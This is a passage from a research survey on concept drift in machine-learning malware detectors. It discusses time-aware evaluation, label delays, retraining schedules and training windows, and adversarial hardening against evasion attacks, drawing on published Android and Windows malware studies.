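Here N is the number of test periods, usually months, and f(x_k) is the score in period k, usually F1. The formula averages the scores of each pair of neighbouring periods and then averages the results, so a perfect detector has an AUT of 1. A detector with monthly scores of 0.9, 0.7, 0.5 and 0.5 has pair averages of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.5, so its AUT is 1.9/3, or about 0.63.

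AUT does not measure whether a detector is improving or decaying. A detector with the same scores in reverse order, rising from 0.5 to 0.9, would also get 0.63, though most defenders would rather have the improving detector at the end of the four months.

Over the 24 test months, the AUT was 0.58 for Drebin, 0.32 for MaMaDroid and 0.64 for a neural network that used Drebin's features. MaMaDroid came last even though it had the highest scores in the original papers. The neural network no longer led in the 2024 extension of *TESSERACT*, which used 259,230 apps from 2014 to 2018. Over 48 months, Drebin had an AUT of 0.50 and the neural network 0.49. Their scores in random cross-validation were 0.85 and 0.84.

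The decay was also uneven in the longer test. Drebin's AUT was 0.72 in the first year, 0.51 in the second, and 0.39 in both the third and the fourth. Its quarterly AUT fell to 0.31 at the start of the third year, was back up to 0.55 by the autumn of the fourth, and dropped to 0.14 in the final three months. Nobody retrained the model, so the recovery must have come from a change in the apps, as kinds of malware that the model could detect became more common again.

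### Labels from the future

Researchers can train a detector only on samples older than the test samples and still use labels that no defender had at the time. Antivirus companies often need weeks or months to recognise a new malicious program, and researchers usually look up the labels long after that.

Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015), in *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, measured how much this matters using 1.1 million programs submitted to VirusTotal between January 2012 and June 2014. Every week they retrained a model and tested it on the following week's submissions. In the strict version, the model learned only from antivirus verdicts that existed at the time of training. They scored its predictions against much later verdicts, after rescanning doubtful files at least eight months after the collection ended.

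At a false positive rate of 0.5 per cent, the strict version detected 72 per cent of the malware. When Miller and colleagues kept the samples in order but trained on the later verdicts, detection rose to 91 per cent. Random cross-validation raised it by only about one more percentage point.

This seems to conflict with the Android results, where putting the apps in chronological order cut Drebin's score by more than a third. The results probably differ because Miller and colleagues retrained weekly, while the Android detectors were not retrained for two years. A week of drift hurts performance very little if the defender has correct labels for everything up to that week. In practice, some of the newest malware enters the training data mislabeled as benign.

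Even a short delay in getting correct labels lowers detection. At a false positive rate of 1 per cent, the model detected 92 per cent of malware when it had the correct labels immediately, 84 per cent when they arrived a week after each program first appeared, and 80 per cent when they took four weeks. With only the verdicts available at the time, it detected 76 per cent. Human experts could recover much of the lost detection. In a simulation where reviewers correctly labelled 80 programs a day, detection at a stricter false positive rate rose from 72 to 89 per cent.

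Antivirus verdicts also shifted almost entirely towards detection. Among programs scanned more than once, 29.6 per cent gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25 per cent lost that many. We would expect this if malware authors revise their programs until scanners miss them, but also if antivirus companies wait before flagging unfamiliar files to avoid false alarms.

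### New malware or changed malware?

Much of the decay could come from changes unrelated to evasion. Criminals write new malware families for new purposes, developers of benign apps adopt new libraries, and Android itself evolves. Changes in benign software are probably not the main cause in the Android data, though. Over the 48 months of the longer *TESSERACT* test, Drebin missed 13,251 malicious apps and wrongly flagged only 3,201 benign ones, although benign apps outnumbered malicious ones by about nine to one.

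Chow, Kan and colleagues, in *Drift Forensics of Malware Classifiers*, tested this directly on Android apps from the same five years. They trained a baseline linear support vector machine on the first six months. For each later month, they trained a second model on the same data plus half of that month's apps, and compared the two models on the other half. They then repeated the comparison, but added only the malicious apps from that half to the second model's training data. It did almost as well as before, so adding that month's benign apps had hardly helped.

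Most of the malware that the informed model caught and the baseline missed belonged to two families, Dnotua and Airpush. Dnotua was absent from the training data and appeared suddenly in the 31st test month. When Chow and colleagues added early Dnotua samples to the training data, performance improved a great deal. Airpush was in the training data from the start, but its later samples looked different. A model trained only on early Airpush samples recognised 51 per cent of the later ones, while a model trained the same way on another family, Revmob, recognised 100 per cent.

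Dnotua's arrival counts as adversarial drift only if somebody designed the family, or chose to spread it, because detectors missed it. Its features give no evidence of that. The two that mattered most were a standard command for starting a background service and a web address belonging to Google's tag manager, a tracking tool about as common in benign apps as in malware.

The jump in the 31st test month may come at least partly from how researchers gathered the apps, rather than from a change in the world. That month is January 2017, when the original 2014–2016 collection had ended and a later extension began. Chow and colleagues warn that their method explains the drift in a data set, including any introduced by the collection process. They also kept only the five largest of 177 families, so they could have missed many small changes.

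Their evidence that families evolve is mixed too. A model trained on early samples of the Kuguo family recognised only 37 per cent of later Kuguo apps, which they take as a sign of evolution. But a model trained on early samples of a different family, Dowgin, and none from Kuguo, recognised 94 per cent of the later Kuguo apps, so those apps can't have been well hidden.

### The program and its wrapping

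Singh and colleagues found almost no drift in the code of three families of Windows malware, Agent, Hupigon and Pcclient. They had more than 3,500 samples spanning over five years, and an antivirus company had already unpacked them. A packer compresses or encrypts a program and attaches a small routine to restore it when it runs. By changing the encryption key, a malware author can produce thousands of files that look unrelated but do the same thing.

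Researchers split each unpacked program from three malware families into pairs of adjacent processor instructions and measured each sample's similarity to an early member of its family. To check that the measure would detect real change, they also applied it to versions of another program, Agobot, with features switched on one at a time. Similarity fell steadily across those versions but stayed level in the three families, where the samples formed several distinct groups that coexisted for years without drifting.

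Singh and colleagues found little benefit from retraining. They trained four kinds of classifier on older samples and again on newer ones. For three of them, accuracy at separating malware from benign programs differed by less than half a percentage point. The accuracy of the fourth, a nearest-neighbour method, fell from 71 to 45 per cent when trained on the newer data.

Their explanation is that the packing and the malicious program inside it evolve separately. If so, a detector that examines packed files may encounter constant change while the program itself barely changes. Packing would then be the main source of drift in these families. This is the best evidence here for adversarial drift, since malware authors repack an unchanged program largely to get it past scanners.

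The evidence is still thin. Singh and colleagues did not measure drift in the packed files, because encrypted data looks random, so they infer the role of packing from the stability of what was left. Many of the samples may also have been repackaged copies of the same program, which would make the code seem stable over time. In the Agent family, 795 samples had the same creation time, to the second, on 25 December 2008. The benign programs were all Windows XP system files, which made the classification task easier than it would be in practice.

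Studies of drift within a family are least likely to capture the most effective disguises. Analysts group programs into families partly by shared code, so they may treat a thoroughly rewritten program as a new family and give it a new name.

### Do new features matter?

Attackers might also defeat a detector by using functions or libraries that it has no features for. In *Is It Overkill?*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues tested how much this contributes to a detector's decay. They distinguish feature-space drift, in which new samples contain previously unseen features, from data-space drift, in which only the distribution over existing features changes. For example, ransomware causes feature-space drift if it starts using a new encryption library. If it just starts writing ten times as many files, that is data-space drift, and a model that already counts file writes can adjust by retraining, without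 new features.

One study used about 311,000 Android apps from 2015 to 2021 and retrained a neural network every month on the previous three months of data. The first version selected its 20,000 most useful features again at each retraining, while the second kept the 20,000 selected in the first three months of 2015. Both performed well for nearly seven years, while a model without retraining decayed. The version with the old features was even slightly better in the later years.

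This happened even though the number of distinct features in the collection grew from about 100,000 to 3.6 million, and only about 2,100 of the original 20,000 still appeared in any app by the end. The result was similar for Windows malware. But these experiments assumed plentiful, correct labels. Chen and colleagues found that updating the features began to matter when the labels were less accurate.

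In the Android data, the 2015 features could still separate malware from benign software in 2021, once the model had learned new weights. This is evidence against data nullification, the extreme case in which attackers imitate benign software until the existing features are useless. It doesn't show why the old weights stopped working, since attackers can evade a model either by rearranging familiar features or by adding unfamiliar ones.

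On the Windows data, the F1 score of the model that Chen and colleagues never retrained fell by 17 per cent after January 2018. Part of that drop reflects a choice by the researchers who compiled the data set, because they deliberately included harder-to-detect malware in the 2018 portion. A decay curve alone would not have revealed this.

### Does a wider gap make attacks easier?

Even unintended drift could help attackers if outdated models are easier to fool. *Adversarial Vulnerability Under Temporal Concept Drift* examines this using Android apps from 2008 to 2020, with features recorded on both emulators and real phones. The researchers trained seven kinds of classifier. They trained some on apps from one year and tested them on other apps from that year. They trained others either on one year, testing them on later years without any update, or on all the years up to a given point, testing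 them on later ones.

To simulate an attack, the researchers trained a simple surrogate model, calculated which feature changes would mislead it, and gave the altered feature lists to the other classifiers. They could change up to nine static features, meaning the permissions and intents an app declares, and on average changed four or five. They measured accuracy under attack and an attack success rate, which here is the share of correct predictions that the attack reversed, counting benign as well as malicious apps.

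Accuracy under attack generally fell further as the gap between training and test years grew. The rank correlation between the gap and the loss ranged from 0.56 to 0.76, depending on the features and devices. A correlation of 1 would mean that a wider gap always went with a larger loss. Models trained on the earliest years, 2008 to 2011, lost the most accuracy.

But accuracy under attack also counts apps that the model would have got wrong anyway, so it falls as the model ages even if attacks become no more effective. The attack success rate, which avoids this problem, hardly changed. For static features and models without updates, the median ratio of the success rate in other years to the rate in the same year was 1.015 on emulators and 0.999 on real phones. Some models became easier to fool, especially old ones using static features, but the typical model mainly became worse at classifying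 apps in general.

Retraining can apparently recover most of the accuracy a model loses under attack without making the model any harder to attack. Again for static features, retraining on all earlier years reduced the loss of accuracy from 10.5 to 3.6 percentage points on emulators and from 9.6 to 1.4 on real phones. But the attack's success rate rose from 22 per cent without retraining to 26 per cent with it on emulators, and from 18 to 24 per cent on real phones.

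For features recorded while the app runs, such as counts of system calls, attacks succeeded less than 1 per cent of the time without retraining. This is weak evidence of robustness, because the researchers allowed each count to change by only one. They also altered lists of features without building the corresponding apps, so some of the successful attacks may be impossible in practice, and some practical ones are missing. Because the researchers added the attacks themselves, we cannot tell from the results how much of the drift between 2008 and 2020 came from real attackers.

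### What would count as evidence of intent

Drift is adversarial if deploying a different classifier would have changed it. Researchers trained the classifiers in these studies on archived samples, after the malware in the test sets had been released, so nobody can have written that malware to evade those classifiers. At most, malware writers were evading the commercial scanners of the day, and some of their tricks also happened to work on a research model with similar features.

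The published decay curves therefore combine ordinary drift with spillover from evasion aimed at other products. A detector that attackers can probe might decay faster. The labels also hide some evasion. *TESSERACT* counts an app as malicious only if at least four antivirus engines flag it, and excludes apps flagged by one to three. A malicious app that fooled every engine would count as benign, and a detector that flagged it would be scored as making a false positive.

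A defender could better estimate how much of the decay attackers cause by keeping a second model secret. Suppose a company trains two detectors of equal quality on the same data but with different features. It uses one to block malware and runs the other silently on the same inputs. In January both miss 5 per cent of attacks. By June, the model in use misses 30 per cent and the secret one 12 per cent. Ordinary drift should affect both about equally, so the 18-point difference is a reasonable estimate of the increase in missed attacks caused by attackers adapting to the model in use. It is probably an underestimate, because a disguise that works on one detector often works partly on another. To be confident in the comparison, the company would need to swap the two models' roles in some regions, in case one decays faster regardless of attackers. It would also need reliable labels for attacks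 that both models missed.

Records of individual attackers would also help. A scanning service could look for an account that uploads slightly different versions of one program until the detections stop, then check whether the last version turns up on victims' machines. The order of the uploads would show what the attacker was responding to, which a collection of finished malware can't show.

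## Does retraining catch up with an adversary who moves again?

Whether retraining can keep up depends partly on how often the defender retrains and how quickly attackers adapt. Suppose that each retraining closes the classifier's current blind spot but leaves another, which attackers take three days to find and move their attacks into. Suppose also that the classifier misses 1 per cent of attacks before the move and 60 per cent after it. If the defender retrains every 30 days, the miss rate is 1 per cent for 3 days and 60 per cent for the other 27, an average of 54.1 per cent. Retraining every 5 days lowers the average to 24.6 per cent. Retraining every 3 days lowers it to 1 per cent, because each blind spot is closed before attackers can use it.

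If T is the number of days between retrainings and d is the number of days the attackers need, then as long as T is at least d,

average miss rate = [1% × d + 60% × (T − d)] / T

Only the ratio of d to T matters. Attackers who halve the time they need cancel the benefit of retraining twice as often.

| Retraining every | Attackers need 1 day | Attackers need 3 days | Attackers need 10 days |
|---|---|---|---|
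| 30 days | 58.0% | 54.1% | 40.3% |
| 5 days | 48.2% | 24.6% | 1% |
| 3 days | 40.3% | 1% | 1% |

The figures of 1 per cent assume that retraining removes a blind spot even if nobody has attacked through it yet, but classifiers mostly learn from attacks that have already happened. A defender who retrains on day 3, just as the attackers arrive, has no examples of the new attack, so the blind spot remains until day 6 and the average is 30.5 per cent. That is worse than with the five-day schedule, but only because of how the dates happen to fall. Daily retraining would remove the blind spot on day 4, for an average of about 16 per cent.

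Even that requires correct labels on the day an attack arrives. If labels take a week, the defender can't learn from the first attacks until day 10, and the average is 42.3 per cent even with daily retraining. The defender would then gain more from faster labels than from more frequent retraining. This matters because, according to Saul and colleagues, periodic retraining on expert labels is the main response to drift in malware detection.

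The example also assumes that attackers have to start their search again after every update. If they already have disguises that work on most models, d is close to zero and the miss rate is about 60 per cent on any schedule. *REPLICANT* (McFadden, Tsingenopoulos and colleagues, 2026) provides some evidence for this. It describes an attack program trained by reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and comes to favour those that earn a reward. The program trained on a surrogate model to learn a general policy for disguising Android malware, then attacked other detectors that returned only a verdict. When the surrogate and the target were of the same type but had trained on apps from different periods, the program got 96.6 per cent of malware past the target within twenty queries, and needed fewer than four on average. It did no better when the training periods matched. Retraining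 the same kind of model on newer apps would therefore have gained the defender almost no time, at least if the new training data contained no disguised malware.

The most doubtful assumption is that the new blind spot is always as large as the old one and as easy to reach. If retraining shrinks the blind spot, the defender can make progress even against attackers who move instantly. Testing this requires an experiment in which the attacker responds to each new model, and many retraining studies don't include one.

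### Schedules and triggers

Defenders can retrain on a fixed schedule or wait until a test suggests that the inputs have changed. Berruz Chungata, Jureček and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Drift Detection and Adaptive Retraining of Malware Classification Models*, compared the two approaches using 23,190 samples from five families of Android malware. They put each family's samples in date order and divided them into batches of 50. The classifier had to distinguish the samples in each batch from those of a second family, which is easier than distinguishing malware from benign apps. It trained on the first 30 samples of a batch and classified the other 20.

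The best trigger was a one-class support vector machine, which draws a boundary around most of the samples in a batch and needs no labels. If the proportion of samples outside the boundary changed enough in a later batch, the system retrained the classifier on that batch. With a small neural network as the classifier, average accuracy was 82.5 per cent without retraining, 96.7 per cent with retraining on every batch, and 94.9 per cent with the trigger, which avoided about 65 per cent of the retrainings.

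These results are optimistic. Berruz Chungata and colleagues tuned the classifiers on the test samples and describe the resulting accuracy as an upper bound. Correct labels for the latest batch were also available immediately. More importantly, no adversary could respond to a new model, because the samples date from 2005 to 2020 and arrived in a fixed order. The study shows that a trigger can save work when malware changes independently of the classifier.

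A trigger could also help against a slow adversary. Suppose attackers need 20 days to move, and the defender can learn only from attacks that have already happened. If the defender retrains every 5 days, the attackers arrive on day 20 and retraining corrects the model on day 25, so the average miss rate is 12.8 per cent. A trigger that produced a corrected model within two days would lower the average to 6.4 per cent, with one retraining instead of five. But attackers who know about the trigger can try not to set it off. *Adversarial Evasion in Non-Stationary Malware Detection* (2026) is about disguises designed to keep drift signals small, and Yang, Lie and Papernot study attacks on a drift detector and a classifier together in *Empirical Analysis of Evasion and Poisoning Against Malware Data Drift Detection* (2026).

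### How much history to keep

Each time the defender retrains, they have to decide how far back the training data should go. A short window lets the classifier adapt quickly, but an old attack may work again once its last examples have left the window. A long window keeps old attacks in the training data, but the classifier is slow to learn new ones because a few recent examples have to outweigh a large amount of older data.

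A single word in a spam filter can show both effects. Suppose a filter receives 1,000 legitimate and 1,000 spam messages a month, retrains at the end of each month, and scores words as naive Bayes does. The word "seminar" appears in 10 per cent of legitimate mail and has never appeared in spam. Then a spammer starts adding it to half of all spam.

A filter trained only on the past month's mail learns after the first month that "seminar" appears in 50 per cent of spam and 10 per cent of legitimate mail, so it counts the word as a sign of spam. But if the spammer leaves the word out for a month, the next model trains on data in which only legitimate mail contains it, and the spammer can again use the word to make spam look legitimate.

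With a twelve-month window, the first month of attacks supplies 500 of the 12,000 spam messages. The word therefore appears in about 4 per cent of spam, which is below 10 per cent, so the filter still treats it as a sign of legitimate mail. This changes only after the third month, when the share reaches 12.5 per cent. If the spammer then stops using the word, it remains useless as a disguise for ten months.

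Dalvi and colleagues got alternating results when spammer and filter took turns. This is an extreme case of the short window, since each new model learned only about the spammer's latest move. *REPLICANT* includes a more realistic test over three years of Android apps. McFadden and colleagues first trained seven detectors on disguised malware until they resisted it. After that, a fixed attack policy succeeded only 0.1 per cent of the time. When they updated the same detectors every month with 400 newly labelled apps, none of them disguised, the same policy's success rate rose to 19.4 per cent. The monthly updates made the detectors much better at recognising current malware but partly erased what they had learned about the attack.

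Including disguised malware in every update largely solved this problem. The old policy then succeeded 0.6 per cent of the time. The average F1 on ordinary apps was 0.490, compared with 0.498 for detectors that received the ordinary updates and never trained on disguised malware. But the attacker in this test did not update its policy in three years, so the 0.6 per cent measures how well the detectors still caught an old attack, and a new one might have succeeded much more often.

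*Detecting Concept Drift in Evolving Malware Families Using Rule-Based Classifier Representations* (2026) lists two common compromises between short and long training windows: training on batches that mix old and new data, and combining the weighted outputs of several classifiers trained on different periods. A defender might also keep old attacks in the training data for longer than old benign inputs, because old attacks are still attacks, while a five-year-old benign app may be a poor guide to what benign apps contain today. This could cause more false alarms if developers of benign apps start to use features that once appeared mainly in malware.

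### An attacker who answers every update

*More Is Never Less* (Herzog, McFadden and Cavallaro, 2026) tested retraining against an attacker who responds to every new model. The dataset was 224,965 Google Play apps uploaded between 2021 and 2024, about one in ten of them malicious. Each detector first trained on the fully labelled apps from 2021. Every month from January 2022, it received a new batch of apps, was given the correct labels for the 400 it was least certain about, and retrained. The first six months were for tuning, and the results cover the 30 months from July 2022 to December 2024.

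The attacker disguised malware by adding pieces of code from benign apps and removed nothing, which keeps the malware working. The attacker could add up to 100 pieces to each app. Knowing everything about the current detector, the attacker chose the piece that lowered the malice score most at each step. Herzog and colleagues calculated what each piece would do to an app's features instead of building and running every altered app.

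They ran the attack in two ways. In one, the attacker disguised malware that the current detector had caught, but the disguised apps never entered the training data. In the other, the attacker disguised every malicious app before it entered retraining, so the detector could learn from any that were chosen for labelling. The attacker worked against the latest version of the detector in both cases, which differed only in whether the detector could learn from the attacks.

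The table shows results for seven of the detectors. Drebin is the linear model from the earlier Android studies, and DeepDrebin is a neural network that uses the same kind of features. TIF is a neural network trained to rely on patterns that stay stable over time. DRMD is a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. The two set models process each feature separately, then keep only the strongest signals. One of them has the same fixed vocabulary of 10,000 features as the other detectors in the table. The other has an open vocabulary. It converts feature names into numbers with a text encoder, so it can use features that were absent from its training data. This is useful because 85 per cent of the distinct features in the test period did not occur in the 2021 apps. Each attack cell gives the attack success rate, followed by the F1 score under attack.

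| Detector | F1 without attack | Attacked apps kept out of retraining | Attacked apps in retraining | Attacker also avoids labelling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Drebin | 0.305 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 | 100%, 0.000 |
| TIF | 0.396 | 100%, 0.000 | 96.7%, 0.019 | 99.4%, 0.004 |
| Random forest | 0.383 | 100%, 0.000 | 79.6%, 0.075 | 72.7%, 0.071 |
| DeepDrebin | 0.375 | 100%, 0.000 | 55.4%, 0.174 | 49.5%, 0.177 |
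| DRMD | 0.436 | 100%, 0.000 | 26.0%, 0.323 | 20.7%, 0.341 |
| Set model, fixed vocabulary | 0.429 | 97.1%, 0.019 | 19.7%, 0.337 | 15.4%, 0.317 |
| Set model, open vocabulary | 0.481 | 96.5%, 0.023 | 24.5%, 0.367 | 24.5%, 0.303 |

Herzog and colleagues calculated attack success rates in two ways. When attacked apps stayed out of retraining, they averaged the monthly rates. When attacked apps entered retraining, some detectors caught only a handful of malicious apps in a month, so they pooled the months and divided the number of successful disguises by the number of malicious apps the detector would have caught without a disguise. The two methods can give very different results. If an attacker successfully disguises 20 of 100 detected apps in one month and 2 of 2 in the next, the monthly average is 60 per cent but the pooled rate is about 22 per cent.

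The difference between a monthly average and a pooled rate can't explain DRMD's fall from 100 to 26.0 per cent, because an average of 100 per cent means every disguise worked in every month, so the pooled rate would also have been 100 per cent. The open-vocabulary model's fall from 96.5 to 24.5 per cent is less exact, but it is far too large to be mainly an effect of the calculation. F1 scores under attack confirm that both models improved when they could learn from attacked apps. DRMD's score rose from zero to 0.323, and the open-vocabulary model's rose from 0.023 to 0.367.

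Neither DRMD nor the open-vocabulary model regained the F1 it had without an attack. DRMD remained 0.113 below that score and the open-vocabulary model 0.114 below, a loss of about a quarter for each. Other detectors gained little from retraining. Of the thirteen detectors whose malice score could fall when the attacker added code, eight still missed at least 79 per cent of the malware they would otherwise have caught. These eight included TIF, which was designed to cope with drift.

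Drebin gained nothing from retraining. Like the spammers who added good words, an attacker who can add a hundred pieces of code can probably always find enough features that a linear model counts as benign to outweigh the evidence of malice. Retraining can change which features the attacker needs, but a new set is always available, much as closing one blind spot in the timing example opens another that is equally useful to the attacker.

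It is harder to say why DRMD and the set models did so much better, because they differ from the other detectors in both design and retraining. DRMD trains on the newest 5,000 labels, so after thirteen months at 400 labels a month it no longer uses anything from 2021. The set models keep what they have learned and adjust it using only the latest 400 labels. Retraining only on fairly recent labels may have helped these detectors learn the disguise quickly. The attacker could choose from the whole stock of code every month and would have reused any old piece that worked again, so the detectors' strong results suggest that old disguises did not become effective again in large numbers. But Herzog and colleagues did not vary the window length alone under attack, so the benefit could also come from the models themselves.

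In a further test, the attacker kept adding code after the detector had classified an app as benign, until the detector was also too confident to select the app for labelling. The attacker had to guess the necessary level of confidence from the previous six months. The extra code helped the attacker against only some detectors, even though it should have left them with fewer examples of the disguise. The success rate against DRMD fell from 26.0 to 20.7 per cent, perhaps because the attacker sometimes guessed wrong and a heavily disguised app received a correct label.

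Both the first and second attackers had a success rate of 24.5 per cent against the open-vocabulary model, but the model's F1 fell from 0.367 to 0.303. The success rate covers only malware that the detector would have caught without a disguise, so the drop in F1 must come from malware that the model now missed even undisguised, or from more false alarms. The second attacker had made the model worse in general, which the success rates alone would not show.

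In the timing example's terms, both of these attackers need no time to move, because they have a disguise ready for each detector as soon as it is in use. If retraining only replaced one blind spot with another equally useful to them, they would have kept succeeding almost every time, however often the detector was retrained. Against the best detectors they succeeded about a quarter of the time or less, so retraining did shrink the part of the blind spot that they could reach. A monotone classifier in the same study, whose malice score can't fall when an attacker adds code, had an F1 of 0.384 with or without an attack. That is lower than the open-vocabulary model's score without an attack, but slightly higher than that model's score after three years of learning from an attack.

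### When both sides learn

The attacker in the Android experiment kept applying the same method to new models. In *Adapting Under Fire*, an experiment on network intrusion by Rivas, Saika and colleagues (2025), both attacker and defender improve with practice. The attacker is a reinforcement-learning program that changes malicious network packets in ways that should leave them working, for instance by altering how many network hops a packet may make before it expires. The defender is a second such program, which decides how to update the classifier. The two take turns over 120 batches of recorded traffic, and the attacker retrains against the new classifier after each update.

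The table shows the classifier's accuracy at four stages on two data sets. The first data set contains traffic recorded over five days in 2017, and the second contains 2023 traffic from a household network of connected devices.

| Traffic | Before any attack | After the first attack | After retraining | After the next attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-IDS 2017 | 97.1% | 64.5% | 91.9% | 78.5% |
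| ACI-IoT 2023 | 97.6% | 68.5% | 86.1% | 68.0% |

For the 2023 data, accuracy is the average of the rates for each class, because the classes differ in size. These figures are for one of the three learning algorithms that Rivas and colleagues tried for the attacker. The other two gave a similar pattern.

On the 2017 traffic, retraining made the classifier less vulnerable to the next attack, though its accuracy was still well below the original level. On the household traffic, the next attack reduced accuracy to the same level as the first had, so retraining helped only until the attacker adapted. Rivas and colleagues emphasise an improvement of 30 per cent after two or three updates with 25 to 30 samples each. That is roughly the size of the recovery before the attacker's next move, so it is little evidence of how long the recovery lasts.

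The choice of update also mattered. The defender's program received rewards mainly for gains in accuracy, with a penalty for using a lot of data. On average it earned small positive rewards for learning from labelled samples, whether it picked random or uncertain ones, and a large negative reward for self-training. Real defenders would find this choice harder, because the program could measure its accuracy on correctly labelled test data after every update.

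This contest is short, though, and an accuracy score from recorded traffic doesn't show whether an attack would achieve its purpose. *Whetstones* (Luo, 2026) reports a contest on isolated virtual machines in which a defence searched for and killed variants of a malicious program. A variant that reliably survived first appeared in the fourth generation.

### Making the attacker's moves first

A defender who can predict how attackers will disguise their inputs can use a program to generate disguised examples and train the classifier on them before attackers try those disguises. The defender also doesn't have to wait for labels, because a disguised version of known spam is still spam.

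Li and Vorobeychik (2016), in *A General Retraining Framework for Scalable Adversarial Classification*, turned this idea into a procedure that works with almost any learning algorithm. The defender trains a classifier and then, for each malicious training example, simulates an attacker looking for the best disguise. Any disguise that works joins the training data with the label "malicious", and the classifier retrains. The loop ends when the simulated attacker can't find any new disguises. In the standard version, an attacker who starts from a malicious input x_i looks for the input x that minimises

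f(x) + c(x, x_i)

Here f(x) is the classifier's malice score, which is negative for inputs it labels benign, and c(x, x_i) is the cost of changing x_i into x. As in the 2004 model by Dalvi and colleagues, the attacker sends x_i unaltered if every disguise that works has too high a cost. Finding the exact best disguise can be very hard, so the program picks features at random and changes each in whatever way helps most. It repeats the search from several starting points in case the first search gets stuck.

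Li and Vorobeychik tested the procedure with two linear classifiers and a neural network, on company email with 2,000 word-frequency features and on images of handwritten digits. Ordinary classifiers did badly when inputs were easy to disguise, especially on the email. After the retraining loop, accuracy remained extremely high and barely depended on how hard inputs were to disguise. Accuracy on undisguised inputs did not fall noticeably and sometimes improved. An earlier method that searched for the best classifier more directly could handle only 15 to 30 features.

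They also derived an upper limit on the classifier's expected losses to such an attacker, under certain conditions. One condition is that the defender never removes the added examples or reduces their weight, so the limit doesn't hold for a defender who drops old attacks to keep the training data recent.

The attacker in this procedure responds to every new model, but the attacker and the data exist only on the defender's computer. The classifier learns to resist the disguises the simulation produces, but real attackers may use others. Li and Vorobeychik checked this with data from an experiment in which people tried to get ten spam and phishing emails past a filter. The people were much less effective than the optimising program. Training on a model of their behaviour made the filter considerably more robust against the messages they had written. This result is encouraging, but the model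 came from the same experiment, and ten emails are a small sample.

*REPLICANT* offers a harder test, because McFadden and colleagues hardened detectors against one attack and then tried another. They ran 15 rounds of retraining on each of seven Android detectors, once with disguises from their reinforcement-learning attack and once with disguises from a greedy attack. The greedy attack, which Herzog and colleagues also used in their 30-month experiment, always adds the most useful piece of code. Both attacks had full access to the detectors.

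| Disguises used in retraining | Success of the learned attack afterwards | Success of the greedy attack afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| From the learned attack | 9.9% | 16.3% |
| From the greedy attack | 62.4% | 35.6% |

Training against the learned attack worked better than training against the greedy attack, even when the greedy attack came next. McFadden and colleagues attribute this to the learned attack's greater variety. The greedy attack keeps choosing from a small group of code pieces, so a detector trained on its disguises learns only a few of the possible routes. The learned attack tries many more during its own training. Hardening also made the detector worse on ordinary apps. In the first test month, average F1 fell from 0.804 to 0.748 when the detector was trained on disguises from the learned attack.

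This casts some doubt on the best results of the 30-month experiment, where DRMD learned from the greedy attack's disguises and then faced more disguises from the same attack. The attack's 26.0 per cent success rate shows how well DRMD resisted a known method. A more varied attacker might have succeeded far more often.

Both experiments also gave the attacker a fixed stock of code. McFadden and colleagues tested what happens when the stock grows. They hardened the detectors using only half of the available pieces, and the learned attack succeeded 8.7 per cent of the time when it was limited to the same half. They then gave the attacker more pieces, a tenth of the total at a time, until it had the full stock and succeeded 91.3 per cent of the time, almost as often as if the detectors had never been hardened. Fifteen rounds of retraining had taught the detectors to resist particular pieces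 of code, and attackers can take new ones from any benign app.

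## Which inputs does retraining learn from, and can attackers exploit the choice?

Retraining can correct an error only if somebody notices it, and successful attacks mostly go unnoticed. In the earlier example, a model receives 99,000 benign inputs and 1,000 attacks a day. After the attackers have moved into its blind spot, it raises 499 alarms a day. Analysts who review every alarm correct 99 false positives and confirm 400 attacks that the model already detected. The 600 attacks it missed are among the 99,501 inputs it labelled benign. If the defender trains on those labels, the next model learns to label the missed attacks benign.

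The defender's records are also misleading. They contain only the 400 attacks that were caught, so the measured false negative rate is zero when the true rate is 60 per cent. Someone who reviewed 80 randomly chosen unflagged inputs each day would find only about one missed attack every two days.

People discover some missed attacks in other ways, but they discover some kinds much sooner than others. Victims of ransomware know at once that something is wrong, while a program that steals passwords may run unnoticed for months. The attacks that stay hidden longest are the least likely to enter the training data with the right label.

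### Late labels and few analysts

*CITADEL* (Haque, Kamol and colleagues, 2025) estimates that malware analysts can review roughly 80 samples a day by hand, while about 300,000 new samples of Android malware appear each month. Even if analysts reviewed no benign apps, they could cover less than 1 per cent of the new malware. *Learn to Adapt* (Kuppa and Le-Khac, 2022) makes a similar estimate for web data, which arrives at more than a million samples a day. Labelling 0.01 per cent of a day's data, or about 100 samples, would take eight hours of continuous work.

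Automatic analysis is faster but still involves delays. In *ADAPT*, Alam, Piplai and Rastogi (2025) point out that sandboxes, the isolated environments in which defenders run suspicious programs, can't keep up with daily submissions. Antivirus verdicts also take time to settle, and Miller and colleagues found that almost all the changes are towards detection.

A benign verdict on a new file is therefore provisional. A defender who never rechecks the first verdict will keep training the classifier on the antivirus companies' early mistakes. Rescanning old files before each retraining is an easy remedy, but it can't correct the label of a malicious program that every scanner still misses.

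### Choosing what to review

In active learning, a program ranks the new inputs and analysts label those at the top. The simplest ranking uses the model's own uncertainty. If f(x) is the model's estimate of the probability that x is malicious, then

uncertainty of x = 1 − max[f(x), 1 − f(x)]

An app with f(x) = 0.55 has an uncertainty of 0.45 and goes near the top of the list, while a well-disguised malicious app with f(x) = 0.02 has an uncertainty of 0.02 and goes near the bottom. Ranking apps by uncertainty is therefore a good way to find attacks that the classifier barely missed or barely caught.

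A drift detector instead measures how closely an input resembles the training data. CADE, a well-known example, uses an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses each input into a short list of numbers and then tries to rebuild the input from them. These numbers are the coordinates of a point, and training moves points of the same class closer together and points of different classes farther apart.

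For each class i, CADE finds the centre of the training points and their median distance from it, m_i. If a new input lies at distance d_i from that centre, then in the version that Yang and colleagues describe,

anomaly score for class i = |d_i − m_i| / (b × m_i)

where b is a constant. The input's drift score is the lowest of its anomaly scores, because it needs to fit only one class. Suppose b is 1.5, and the median distance is 2 for benign files and 4 for malware. A new file lies 8 from the benign centre and 10 from the malware centre. Its anomaly scores are 6/3 = 2 and 6/6 = 1, so its drift score is 1. A file 2.5 from the benign centre has a drift score of at most 0.17, and an analyst is unlikely to examine it.

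Chen, Ding and Wagner (2023) found in *Continuous Learning for Android Malware Detection* that CADE has trouble when most inputs are benign. They trained an autoencoder the way CADE does, on benign apps and two malware families, then gave it apps from a third family. About half of the new malware landed in or near the benign region. CADE's training treats two malware families as no more alike than malware and benign apps, so it does nothing to place an unfamiliar family closer to other malware.

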